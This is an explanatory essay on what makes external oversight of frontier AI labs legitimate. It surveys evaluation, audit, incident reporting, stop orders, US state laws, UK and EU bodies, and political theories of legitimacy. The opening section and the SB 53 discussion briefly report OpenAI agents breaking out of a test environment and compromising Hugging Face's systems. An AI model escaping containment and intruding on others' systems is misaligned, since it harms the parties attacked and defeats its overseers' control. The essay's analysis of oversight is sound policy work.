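# External oversight of frontier AI labs: what makes it legitimate when the public does not take part

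## Who can examine, investigate or stop a frontier AI lab?

A frontier AI lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or xAI. These models write software, answer expert questions in biology and chemistry, and increasingly act as agents, carrying out long tasks on computers with little human supervision. Until about 2023, labs were subject to ordinary business law, but hardly anyone outside them had any special power over how they built or released a model.

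Since then, several outside bodies have gained some power over labs. Government institutes test models before release. Several US states have passed laws under which labs must publish safety plans or report serious accidents. The European Union can demand a lab's documents, and private organisations test models under contract with the labs. An external overseer is any body outside the lab, public or private, that examines or constrains it. Members of the public have almost no part in this oversight, since they neither choose the testers nor vote on their conclusions.

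*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts two events from the summer of 2026 that show how unsettled oversight arrangements are. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used an export-control measure to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its strongest models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, without knowing where it came from. Neither the government nor Hugging Face relied on a law written for stopping AI.

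### Four powers

Oversight covers four powers: evaluation, audit, incident authority and the stop order. They differ in what an outsider can see and what the lab has to give up.

Evaluation means testing what a model can do and how it behaves. An evaluator might check whether a model can plan a cyber-attack, or whether it lies about its own actions. In the least intrusive form, the evaluator uses the product that any customer can buy, and the lab provides no extra access. The test becomes more intrusive when the lab hands over a model before release, switches off its safeguards for the tester or gives access to its internal workings. An embedded evaluator works inside the lab with access close to an employee's. An ordinary evaluation doesn't examine the company. Finding that a model refuses to help with a weapon doesn't tell the tester who could steal the model, or how managers reacted the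 last time a test went badly.

Auditors use non-public information to check a lab's claims, controls and practices against a stated standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists what an auditor may need: model internals, training processes, records of how the company allocates its computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. It also grades audits on four levels, according to how far the auditor has to take the company's word. The best current audits match the first level. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out material deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues judge the top two levels not yet feasible. Even a good audit today therefore depends partly on trusting the lab. Auditors usually get access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and the lab has much influence over the timing,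 the scope and what gets published. To guard against capture, in which an overseer comes to favour the interests of those it oversees, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and observe cooling-off periods between jobs.

Incident authority is the power to demand reports, investigate or order action when an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm. Reporting is less intrusive than investigation because the lab decides whether something reportable has happened and writes the account itself. In an investigation, the overseer seeks logs, messages and testimony that the lab might prefer to withhold, and the findings can lead to a penalty. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, can demand documents and testimony from almost any company under a statute far older than the AI industry.

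A stop order is a binding order to suspend, restrict or withdraw a model or a training run. Few laws provide for one. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding stopping requirements in seven. The US Congress has not created such a regime for AI, and Executive Order 14,409, which the president signed a week before the June directive, expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models.

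The power to inspect a lab is separate from the power to make decisions for it, so these powers don't fit on a single scale from mild to severe. A deep audit exposes nearly everything a lab has but leaves every decision with its managers, while a stop order takes the biggest decision away from them and may involve no inspection at all. The June directive was close to a stop order without inspection. The government cited a demonstrated way around the safeguards, but it disclosed no specific national-security finding and did not publish the directive. A body that only inspects arguably needs less justification than one that decides, though it still needs some, because inspection can expose trade secrets and intrude on employees' privacy.

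### Who holds them in late 2026

The table gives the main powers as they stand, including some that legislators have enacted but that have yet to begin.

| Holder and power | Basis | Start | Can the lab refuse? | Where the public enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation: evaluation | Voluntary agreements | August 2024 | Yes | Nowhere |
| US Commerce Department: stop order through export controls | Executive directive, legal basis unstated | Used 12 June 2026 | No | Nowhere |
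| US Federal Trade Commission: investigation | Statute (general consumer law) | Long in force | No, but it can contest a demand | Complaints; comments on proposed settlements |
| California Office of Emergency Services: incident reports, risk summaries | Statute (SB 53) | 1 January 2026 | No | Reads safety frameworks; may report incidents |
| New York DIGIT office: incident reports, risk summaries, registration | Statute (RAISE Act) | 1 January 2027 | No | Reads safety frameworks; may report incidents |
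| Outside auditors in Illinois: audit | Statute (SB 315) | Start of 2027 | No | Reads safety frameworks |
| Connecticut Attorney General: enforcement of whistleblower rules | Statute (SB 5) | 1 October 2026 | No | Nowhere |
| Connecticut verification organisations: audit | Statute (pilot programme) | 1 October 2027 | Yes | Can see that a lab takes part |
| EU AI Office: documents, evaluation, restriction of models | Statute (AI Act) | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | No | No direct part; firms that build on a model may complain |
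| UK AI Security Institute: evaluation | Ministerial decision and agreements with labs | November 2023 | Yes | Reads published results |
| Private evaluators and auditors | Contract | Varies | Yes | Reads what the parties publish |

The column on refusal gives the legal position, which can differ from practice. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the US Commerce Department, tests models under memoranda that Anthropic and OpenAI first signed in August 2024 and that the government had extended to Microsoft, Google and xAI by May 2026. The memoranda don't require a lab to wait for permission before releasing a model. Yet Perez notes that OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model in June 2026 at the government's request, though under protest. The same government had just taken a competitor's models off the market, so OpenAI may not have felt free to refuse.

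A legal duty can also cost a lab little to break. New York's maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*). The heaviest duties fall on companies with annual revenues above $500 million, so the maximum penalty for a first violation is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, and far less for the largest labs.

### The state laws

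California passed the first US frontier AI law, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Alston & Bird, a law firm. A year earlier he had vetoed SB 1047, a stronger bill that would have required developers to build a shutdown capability into their models. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) explain in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that most of SB 53's duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risk, protect against it and respond to dangerous incidents. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries,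 or more than $1 billion in damage, through weapons, through crimes or cyber-attacks that an AI system commits without meaningful human oversight, or through a system that evades control.

The law lets each lab decide what its framework says, then requires the lab to follow it. A lab that changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within thirty days. Breaking a commitment in the framework is therefore a breach of law, but an overseer has no grounds to object that the commitment was too weak.

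SB 53 also requires labs to send the Office of Emergency Services periodic assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, and to report critical safety incidents within fifteen days, or much sooner where lives are in danger. Singer and Phillips-Robins point out that the bar for a reportable incident is high. An event counts if it causes death, injury or catastrophic harm, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. It is doubtful that this wording would require a lab to report an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, which caused no deaths and no billion-dollar loss. The law also protects whistleblowers inside labs.

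New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely follows California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and its duties begin on 1 January 2027. The two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, but the laws differ in how they are administered. New York's bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), gives labs 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It also requires large labs to submit summaries of risk from internal use every three months, and creates a dedicated office within the Department of Financial Services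 to administer the law.

Large labs must also register. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, none of them may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a current disclosure statement and paying a share of the costs. The requirement resembles a licence in that a lab that failed to file would be running its model unlawfully, but a lab with a dangerous model can still meet both conditions. Perez interprets the state laws generally as imposing duties to report, assess or disclose, without conferring any power to halt a system.

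The New York text is also the clearest about the public's role. Anyone may report a critical safety incident to the office, which "shall" review developers' reports and "may" review those from the public. Incident reports and risk assessments are exempt from the state's freedom-of-information law, but starting in 2028 the office will publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* explains that, under the Act as Hochul first signed it, the Attorney General can sue a lab but a private person cannot.

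It is hard to say how well this will work, because the office, called DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), is new. It made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The hire, Marc Gilman, is deputy director for the RAISE Act and joined department staff already working on the law (WRFA, *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*). Hochul said then that the state could also require a "kill switch", which the Act does not do. The registration portal is open, and the Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November (National Law Review, *New York RAISE Act*). The state has also launched a centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review the labs' frameworks. If the labs cooperate with the centre,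 New York would have its own evaluators, which California's law does not provide. Illinois's SB 315 imposes similar duties from the start of 2027 and also requires independent audits.

Since 1 October 2026, Connecticut's SB 5 has barred frontier developers from retaliating against employees who report catastrophic risks. Large frontier developers must also open an anonymous internal reporting channel by 1 January 2027. The maximum civil penalty is $1,000 per violation, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026). Connecticut does not require safety plans, model evaluations or public transparency reports, according to Kilpatrick's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Legislation*.

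The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) sets up a pilot programme for independent verification organisations (IVOs), private assessors that a government licenses to examine AI developers. The pilot runs from 1 October 2027 to 31 March 2031, and the Department of Consumer Protection may approve at most five organisations. Labs do not have to take part. A lab that takes part and passes can use the result as evidence if a private party sues it for injury or property damage, but only for harms within the verifier's approved scope. The result cannot be used as evidence in a case that the Attorney General or a state agency brings. A lab also cannot use it if the lab acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make the corrections that the verifier required. Two California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, take up related ideas.

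The weak point is that private applicants draft the safety standard. Under the Act, each applicant proposes its own definition of an acceptable level of risk, its own metrics and its own targets, and the department approves or rejects these with the rest of the application. Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for the model, nevertheless describes the safety standards as "set by the state". The commissioner can revoke an approval if a verified model causes the harm that the programme was supposed to prevent. But the Act includes no step at which the people of Connecticut can comment on how much risk an applicant proposes they should accept.

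### Britain and the European Union

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, is among the best-known public evaluators of frontier models. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It grew out of a taskforce his government had set up earlier that year. No Act of Parliament created the institute, and none gives it the power to demand a model, a document or an interview. It tests models with the labs' consent, under agreements that a lab could decline to renew.

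Ministers set the institute up in months and could recruit specialists without waiting for a bill. But ministers also decide whether it continues to exist and what its remit is. In February 2025 they gave it its present name and focused it more on security threats such as weapons and cyber-attacks, without needing a vote in Parliament. Parliament can question the minister about the institute but has never had to decide its purpose.

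The EU, by contrast, legislated first. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose models. Enforcement is split between the EU's AI Office and national market surveillance authorities, and a voluntary code of practice gives model providers detailed guidance on how to comply (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). Lawmakers have postponed the duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as in education or the courts, to December 2027 and August 2028. The rules for general-purpose models already apply, and since August 2026 the Commission, which includes the AI Office, has been able to enforce them with fines and, if necessary, restrict a model.

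### Legitimacy, and what "without public participation" means

Most of these bodies hold their power by delegation, which means that another body has given them a limited power and they must answer for how they use it. This requires accountability, which is a duty to explain their conduct to a body that can question them and impose consequences. Whether an overseer has a right to its power is a separate question.

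Legitimacy is what gives a body the right to exercise power. It differs from legality, which is a proper basis in law, and from effectiveness, which is success in achieving a purpose. Until 1832 Old Sarum, an English hill without a resident voter, sent two members to the House of Commons. This was lawful, but it is hard to see what right it gave those two members to make law for anybody. The June directive was effective, in that both models disappeared from the market. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but objected that this one had acted outside any transparent statutory process grounded in technical facts. Even if the company was wrong about the danger, its objection concerned the legitimacy of the order rather than its effectiveness.

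Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a body has the right to its power. Surveys can measure this belief, but they often measure a related attitude instead. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians in which 48 per cent were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38 per cent were optimistic or excited. These results may suggest that Californians want oversight, but they are not evidence of which overseer Californians would accept.

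Public participation means that members of the public take part in a decision themselves, not through elected representatives or experts. A jury is a familiar example. Another would be a panel of randomly chosen citizens with a binding vote on whether a lab may release a model. People often use the same term for four other things. Representation means that people elect someone to decide for them, as New Yorkers elected the legislators who passed the RAISE Act. Consultation means that officials ask for views but remain free to ignore them. For example, the working group behind the California report circulated a draft in March 2025, collected comments through a feedback form and published its final version that June. Contestability means that affected people can in practice challenge a decision and have it reviewed. Publicity means only that people can find out what an overseer or a lab has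 done.

An overseer therefore acts without public participation when members of the public, as such, have no part in its decisions. Filing a complaint does not count as participation, and neither does sending an incident report that an official may or may not read. Such an overseer can still owe its existence to an elected legislature, hold consultations, publish its findings and face challenges in court. Every overseer in the table acts without public participation by this definition, but they differ in how far they have these other features. An elected legislature created New York's office and some of its work is public, but anyone other than the labs has very little ability to contest its decisions. The British institute is linked to voters through a minister. The Commerce Department answers to an elected president, but it issued its order to Anthropic without consultation and did not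 publish the text.

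## What can make power legitimate when those affected take no part?

Nobody elects the people who test, audit or stop AI models, so an election cannot directly justify what they do. Political theorists have studied this problem for decades in other institutions, mainly central banks, courts, the World Bank and European Union bodies. They disagree about whether the source of power matters more than its results, and about what officials owe to people who never had a say.

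### By the people, for the people and with the people

In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (1998), the political scientist Fritz Scharpf uses Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government of the people, by the people and for the people to distinguish two reasons why citizens might have a duty to obey a decision they dislike. A decision has input legitimacy (government by the people) when it grew out of the preferences of those it binds. It has output legitimacy (government for the people) when it serves their common interest and deals with a problem they could not solve alone, through markets or by voluntary cooperation.

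Output legitimacy seems to suit expert oversight well. Hardly any citizen can test whether a model would help someone build a weapon, and a lab racing its competitors has a motive to test less than it should. An agency that caught dangerous models would do something the public needs and cannot do for itself. But in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, Scharpf (2003) says output legitimacy also includes protection against officials who abuse their power, through courts, bills of rights and divided authority. Each safeguard gives somebody else a way to block action, so an agency with many safeguards will find it harder to act.

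Some theorists think good results can be enough to make power legitimate. According to Scharpf, the political scientist Giandomenico Majone argued that the EU mostly makes efficient regulations, which raise general welfare without violating anyone's significant interests, and that such rules need no democratic input. Scharpf replies that regulation nearly always has losers. Opening state monopolies to competition may have helped telephone customers, but it destroyed hundreds of thousands of jobs. AI oversight has losers too. A stop order costs the lab revenue and takes a tool away from its users, while approving a model exposes people outside the lab to its risks.

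Scharpf also holds that the need for justification grows with the interests at stake. A policy that seriously interferes with life, liberty or property needs a stronger argument than one that makes everybody better off. On that view, an institute that only publishes test results needs fairly little justification, far less than a body that can take a product off the market.

He doubts that success on one side can fully make up for failure on the other. Democracies accept independent agencies, but generally because a legislature has specified their purposes and means, and could reverse their decisions or end their independence by ordinary law. For input legitimacy, the difficulty is deciding who should provide the input. When the German central bank set interest rates in the 1990s, it could affect unemployment in France, where nobody had voted for its policy. Frontier models raise the same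 difficulty on a larger scale. The directive of June 2026 cut off foreign nationals, who generally cannot vote in American elections.

Vivien Schmidt thought that theorists had paid too little attention to what happens between the vote and the result. *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2010) proposes a third kind of legitimacy, throughput legitimacy, which depends on the quality of the process and on consultation with the people. The journal version lists the components of throughput legitimacy as efficacy, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness to organised interests. An AI overseer could score well on these by publishing its methods, enforcing conflict-of-interest rules and hearing from groups other than the labs.

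Consultation tends to favour groups with the resources to take part. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) reports that critics of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models complained that its drafters gave industry better access than civil society. An agency could also follow every procedure correctly while pursuing a goal that nobody authorised. Schmidt (2019) accepts this limit in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?*, calling throughput legitimacy indispensable but no substitute for input or output legitimacy.

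### Deferring to a better judge

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asked what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". His answer, the service conception of authority, is that an authority earns obedience by helping people do what they already have reason to do.

*The Service Conception* (Kirby, 2017) sets out three conditions for legitimate authority. The normal justification condition requires that trying to follow the authority's directives help a person act on the reasons that already apply to her better than she otherwise would. The dependence condition requires the authority to base its directives on those same reasons. An overseer that blocked a model to help a rival lab would fail this condition. The independence condition limits authority to matters where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself, so even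 a brilliant matchmaker has no authority over whom anyone marries.

Raz thinks that where the conditions hold, the directive replaces the subject's own weighing of the reasons for and against, rather than adding one more reason to weigh. An invented example shows why this can be sensible. A lab has to decide 100 times whether to release a model. On its own, it would misjudge 20 of the cases. An overseer with better testers and no sales targets would misjudge 8, including 4 that the lab also misjudges. They therefore disagree in 20 cases, and the overseer is right in 16 of them.

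A lab that always defers to the overseer makes 8 mistakes, while one that always follows its own judgment makes 20. If the lab overrules the overseer in half of their disagreements, with no special skill at picking which half, it can expect to add 8 mistakes and avoid 2, for a total of 14. Overruling would help only if the lab were right in more than half of the cases it picked, and it is right in only a fifth of the disagreements overall. Unless the lab has a good way to identify the cases where it is right, it should defer every time, even when it feels sure.

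The totals don't reflect how bad each mistake is. If all 8 of the overseer's mistakes let dangerous models out, while 16 of the lab's 20 only delayed safe ones, the overseer would release 8 dangerous models and the lab 4. The overseer would do more harm despite making fewer mistakes.

Somebody must decide what counts as a mistake before anyone can count mistakes, so better numbers would not settle the matter. Suppose that another model would speed up medical research but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an accident that kills thousands of people. The lab and the overseer could agree on both the benefit and the probability and still disagree about whether to release it. The overseer's record of 8 mistakes doesn't resolve this disagreement, because anyone who scored the earlier decisions must already have assumed an acceptable level of risk. The record shows who applies a threshold more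 reliably, but it doesn't give either of them the right to choose the threshold for other people.

The argument leaves those other people out. The lab has a reason to defer because it would make fewer mistakes. But if the overseer approves the model, the people who might die in the accident have received no directive and have deferred to nobody. The independence condition may even count against the overseer. Raz has personal autonomy in mind, but a political community could likewise claim that it should decide for itself how much danger to accept, even if it decides badly. Connecticut's pilot programme treats the two questions as one by letting would-be testers propose the acceptable level of risk.

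Several philosophers think that Raz has explained something other than a right to command. Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, argues that the benefits of obedience are the wrong kind of reason for authority. I would be richer if I obeyed my thriftier neighbour, but she has no right to give me orders and I do her no wrong by ignoring them. David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for inferring a right to rule from superior knowledge, as Rost (2026) explains in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*. The essay *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that Raz's test also fails to capture when elected governments are legitimate. According to the journal's summary of Raz's article, others have objected that political authority needs a special bond between rulers and ruled. Cristina Lafont goes further and rejects arrangements that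 expect citizens to defer blindly to experts.

Raz also requires that people be able to know an authority is legitimate, which is a hard requirement for a new overseer to meet. Kirby finds support in Raz's work for both answers to whether the subject must also believe it. If belief is necessary, a lab that sincerely distrusts a competent overseer owes it no obedience. If belief is unnecessary, the lab can be bound without judging for itself that the overseer deserves to be followed, and Raz can no longer claim that authority leaves people self-reliant. Legitimacy is also hard to check in practice. A model that an overseer holds back never causes the accident that would have proved the decision right, so nobody can easily count the overseer's 8 mistakes. New York's DIGIT office is so new that it has hardly any record to check.

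### Power over people, and reasons they can accept

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, which means that no one else has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere arbitrarily in a person's life. On this view, good results do not make up for uncontrolled power. The usual example is a slave with a kindly master. The master may never give a cruel order, but the slave is unfree because he depends on the master's continuing good will. Control over the master's power would free him. Rost draws the test for institutions from this idea, which is that the people under an institution's power must be able to contest, constrain and direct what it does.

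The principle of non-domination supports both overseeing labs and restraining their overseers. A lab that alone decides which systems to release has power over people who will lose work to those systems or suffer attacks made with them, even if the lab is sincerely committed to safety. But an overseer that could withdraw any model for reasons of its own would have the same kind of power over the lab and its customers.

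The weakness in Pettit's definition is that uncontrolled capacity to interfere with others is everywhere. A large enough crowd could overpower anyone, and no one sits above a final court of appeal. If any such capacity destroys freedom, no one has ever been free, but if only some does, the definition alone doesn't settle how much control is enough. Contestation is also easier for some people than others. A lab knows when an overseer has ruled against it and can quickly hire lawyers, while people put at risk by a release may never learn that there was a decision to contest.

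In Rost's summary, the American philosopher John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only when officials exercise it under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. Officials must also be able to justify their use of power by public reason, in terms accessible to people with different religions and philosophies. This standard is attractive where the public is absent because it does not require every citizen to take part in each decision. But Rawls was writing about the basic structure of a state, so applying the standard to each ruling of a technical agency goes further than he did.

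A modest standard would require an overseer to explain, in terms an informed outsider could assess, what harm it fears, what evidence it has and why the harm outweighs the benefit. The Commerce Department's unpublished directive of June 2026 did not meet even this standard.

Opponents of public justification say that it relies too heavily on the word "reasonable", because reasonable people disagree about justice nearly as much as they disagree about religion. The problem is worse for frontier AI, because Rawls let citizens rely on the methods and conclusions of science where these are uncontroversial, and much of the science of AI risk is controversial. An overseer may also have to publish its criteria but withhold part of its evidence, since a complete account of how a model helps with a biological weapon would itself help someone build one.

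### Answering to those who gave the power, or to those who live with it

All these theories lead to accountability, but they don't settle who power-holders should answer to. *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) distinguishes a participation model, in which power-holders answer to the people affected by their actions, from a delegation model, in which they answer to whoever entrusted them with power. Elections normally combine the two, because the voters who choose a government also live under its laws.

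The delegation and participation models of accountability lead to different conclusions about the World Bank. Governments created and fund the Bank, and Grant and Keohane cite its former chief economist Joseph Stiglitz as an example of the senior officials who have to resign when they severely antagonise the US government. This is how accountability should work under the delegation model, but it is a failure under the participation model, because the Bank should answer to the poor people its policies affect.

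Delegation takes two forms. An agent carries out the wishes of a principal, roughly as an employee does for an employer. A trustee has discretion and must use it faithfully for the purposes of the office. Judges are trustees, and sometimes have a duty to defy the politicians who appointed them. An expert overseer of AI would have to be mostly a trustee, because legislators would create it to make judgments they can't make themselves. The legislators would then need to write down what the office is for, because otherwise nobody could tell an unpopular but proper decision from an abuse of power.

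Under the participation model, it is hard to decide who counts as affected. Grant and Keohane point out that if being affected gave people a right to take part, everyone who buys petrol could join the deliberations of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel. No existing institution could list everyone a frontier model affects: its users, the workers it replaces, the companies it may help someone attack and, in the worst case, people who have never heard of it.

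The delegation model also has a gap. Grant and Keohane warn that people who associate accountability only with delegation will overlook multinational companies, which acquired their power without anyone delegating it to them. This clearly applies to AI labs, since no public body gave OpenAI or Anthropic the task of building these systems. Meanwhile, an auditor hired by a lab can be fully accountable to the lab without being accountable to the public.

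Grant and Keohane identify seven accountability mechanisms that operate in world politics without a global electorate. Hierarchical, supervisory, fiscal and legal accountability rely heavily on delegation: a superior dismisses a subordinate, one body supervises another, a funder withholds money, or a court applies a rule. Market, peer and reputational accountability involve participation of a sort, by investors, customers, fellow professionals and a diffuse public. Labs already face pressure from all of these, though people influence markets in proportion to their money. Grant and Keohane reserve the word accountability for judgment after the fact, so it covers an overseer that fines a lab after a release, while one whose consent the lab needs before release is a check on the lab.

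In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane propose a standard for bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which no global electorate has authorised. Such an institution needs the continuing consent of democratic states. It must also avoid serious injustice, deliver benefits that feasible alternatives would not, and live up to its own procedures and goals. Outsiders can't check any of this without information, so the institution has to supply it and let independent critics challenge its conduct and aims. They treat these criteria as matters of degree, and an imperfect body can qualify.

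One weakness of this realism is that whether an institution delivers a comparative benefit depends on which alternatives count as feasible. An overseer that a government sets up in a hurry may pass because nothing better exists yet, and the people who run it have little reason to want a better alternative. Democratic states can also consent to things their citizens know little about or do not want.

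### Seven tests for an overseer

No one theory covers everything an overseer does, but together they support seven tests.

| Test | Question | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Did elected representatives, or a body that answers to them, grant this power? | Scharpf on input; Grant and Keohane on delegation; Buchanan and Keohane |
| Bounded mandate | Does a public text limit the overseer's purposes and means? | Scharpf on agencies; the trustee model; Raz |
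| Public reasons | Does the overseer explain its decisions in terms that outsiders can assess? | Rawls; Schmidt |
| Accountability | Must it explain its conduct to a body that can impose consequences? | Grant and Keohane; Schmidt |
| Contestability | Can the lab and other affected people get a decision reviewed and changed? | Pettit; Buchanan and Keohane |
| Performance | Does it judge better than the lab or another available overseer would? | Raz; Scharpf on output |
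| Revocability | Can elected representatives withdraw or reshape the power? | Scharpf on agencies; Pettit |

Of the grounds for legitimacy, performance and authorisation conflict most sharply. On Raz's view, a private evaluator with the best testers might have a claim to a lab's obedience that a new state office lacks. Scharpf would favour the office, because a legislature has set its purpose and can change it. Estlund's point that expertise does not by itself give someone the right to rule supports Scharpf, but it does not make an incompetent office any safer.

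Revocability can damage performance too. If ministers can quickly abolish an overseer, its staff may hesitate to criticise a lab that ministers like. Making the overseer hard to abolish protects its staff but weakens the voters' last remedy. Contestability takes time, which an overseer may not have when an AI system is already attacking computers. Publishing the full reasons for a decision can reveal dangerous information. An overseer can also be accountable to the legislature that created it while ignoring people in other countries who face the same risk.

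These theories provide no ranking of the seven, but Scharpf's point about stakes suggests how strictly to apply them. An evaluator that only publishes its findings can operate without an elected body's permission, as a newspaper does. The case for authorisation and contestability becomes very strong when an overseer can enter a lab without the lab's consent or take a model away from its users.

### Rost's comparison of six arrangements

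Tony Rost, who directs an AI-governance institute in Portland, Oregon, tried to apply criteria of this kind to working institutions in a comparison published in April 2026. He asked the same six questions about algorithmic sentencing tools in American courts, the US regulation of AI medical devices, the EU AI Act, nuclear inspection, the UK AI Security Institute and the labs' voluntary commitments. He rated each of the 36 answers strong, adequate, strained or failing.

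Rost's criteria partly overlap with the seven tests. He defines legitimacy as public justification in Rawls's sense, and his idea of non-domination follows Pettit's. For accountability, he uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's three conditions of information, debate and judgment. Corrigibility means that outsiders can correct or halt the AI system. Subsidiarity means that decisions are made at the lowest level that can handle them. Institutional resilience means that the arrangement can survive the failure of one of its parts. His ratings for the three arrangements closest to frontier AI follow.

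| Criterion | EU AI Act | UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Strained | Strained | Failing |
| Accountability | Strained | Adequate | Failing |
| Corrigibility | Adequate | Failing | Strained |
| Non-domination | Strained | Strained | Failing |
| Subsidiarity | Adequate | Adequate | Strained |
| Institutional resilience | Adequate | Strained | Failing |

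The EU result shows why authorisation and public reasons need separate tests. Rost calls the EU AI Act the most democratically authorised AI regulation in the world, yet he rates its legitimacy as strained. One reason is that the Act relies on unelected engineers at European standards bodies to turn ideas such as fairness and human oversight into technical specifications. Its accountability suffers because many providers assess themselves and only three of the 27 member states had designated both required national authorities by early 2025.

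The UK institute scores better on accountability. It publishes reports and its testing software, and a parliamentary committee can question its work. But Rost notes that when a lab refuses access before release, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public. He gives the institute a failing rating on corrigibility because it can't compel disclosure or block a release. The voluntary commitments score worst. The labs write them, judge whether they have kept them and can revise them alone, as Anthropic did with its safety policy in May 2025.

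Non-domination is strained or failing in five of the six arrangements, and legitimacy in four. Each of the other criteria falls short in at most three. Rost suggests that legitimacy and non-domination are harder to secure because both require people to understand what an AI system is doing. By contrast, an official can order a shutdown without understanding the system.

The evidence for that explanation is thin, as Rost acknowledges. The most capable systems in his sample also have some of the weakest institutions, so capability and poor design could each account for the pattern, and six cases are too few to tell which does. He also devised the framework, chose the cases and made every rating himself. He names three ratings that another analyst could reasonably change: the EU's subsidiarity and resilience, and the subsidiarity of the voluntary commitments.

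A second rater might well question other ratings. Rost rates voluntary commitments above the UK institute on corrigibility only because he gives labs credit for correcting themselves. His scale reserves "failing" for arrangements in which no external mechanism can correct or halt the system, and he concedes that a reviewer could argue for giving voluntary commitments that rating. His discussion of non-domination in Britain also focuses on the labs' power over the institute, although his question is how much control affected people have. The ratings are too uncertain to add up and use to rank the institutions, so they are best read as organised arguments about each one.

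Some of the facts have changed since April. The European Commission gained enforcement powers in August, which strengthens the EU's claim to corrigibility, though Rost's scale also requires evidence that the powers have been used. The UK institute has gained no comparable powers.

The term "voluntary commitments" is less accurate than it was. Rost wrote that no outside body could impose consequences on a lab for unsatisfactory safety performance, but California's SB 53 already bound large labs to their published frameworks by then, so the accountability rating was arguably too harsh even at the time. More state laws take effect in 2027.

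Rost also wrote that no institution could compel a frontier lab to withdraw a deployed model. Two months later, the Commerce Department's directive in effect forced Anthropic to withdraw two. The directive would count as progress if corrigibility were the only criterion. It is harder to call it progress on legitimacy or non-domination, because the users who lost access had no public reasons to assess and no evident way to challenge the order.

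## How does authority pass from voters to an expert overseer?

A legislature that creates an overseer gives up some control over the decisions that follow. Voters elect the legislators but not the official who licenses a testing company, and most will never hear of the company. The company's judgment can carry public authority only if that authority passes from voters to legislators, from legislators to the official, and from the official to the company.

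### Why legislatures give power away

In a 2002 article, the political scientists Mark Thatcher and Alec Stone Sweet set out the usual reasons legislators delegate power to "non-majoritarian institutions", public bodies that voters don't elect and elected politicians don't directly manage. Legislators lack technical knowledge and can't rewrite a statute every time the facts change. Sometimes they want another body to take the blame for an unpopular decision, and they may also want to make a promise that people will believe.

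Two reasons to delegate, expertise and speed, apply easily to frontier AI. Few members of Congress could judge whether a test of a model's biological knowledge was hard enough, and a statute that listed approved tests would soon be out of date.

Giandomenico Majone thought the most important reason to delegate power was to make a government's promises credible. A government that promises low inflation will be tempted to stimulate the economy before an election, so people don't fully believe it. Handing interest rates to a central bank makes the promise credible because the government can't easily take the decision back. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) describes how the US Federal Reserve is protected from such interference. Its governors serve staggered fourteen-year terms, the president can remove them only for cause, and the bank funds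 itself with interest from the government securities it holds. A government could similarly promise to hold back dangerous AI models, then be tempted to relent when a lab threatened to move abroad or a rival country released something better.

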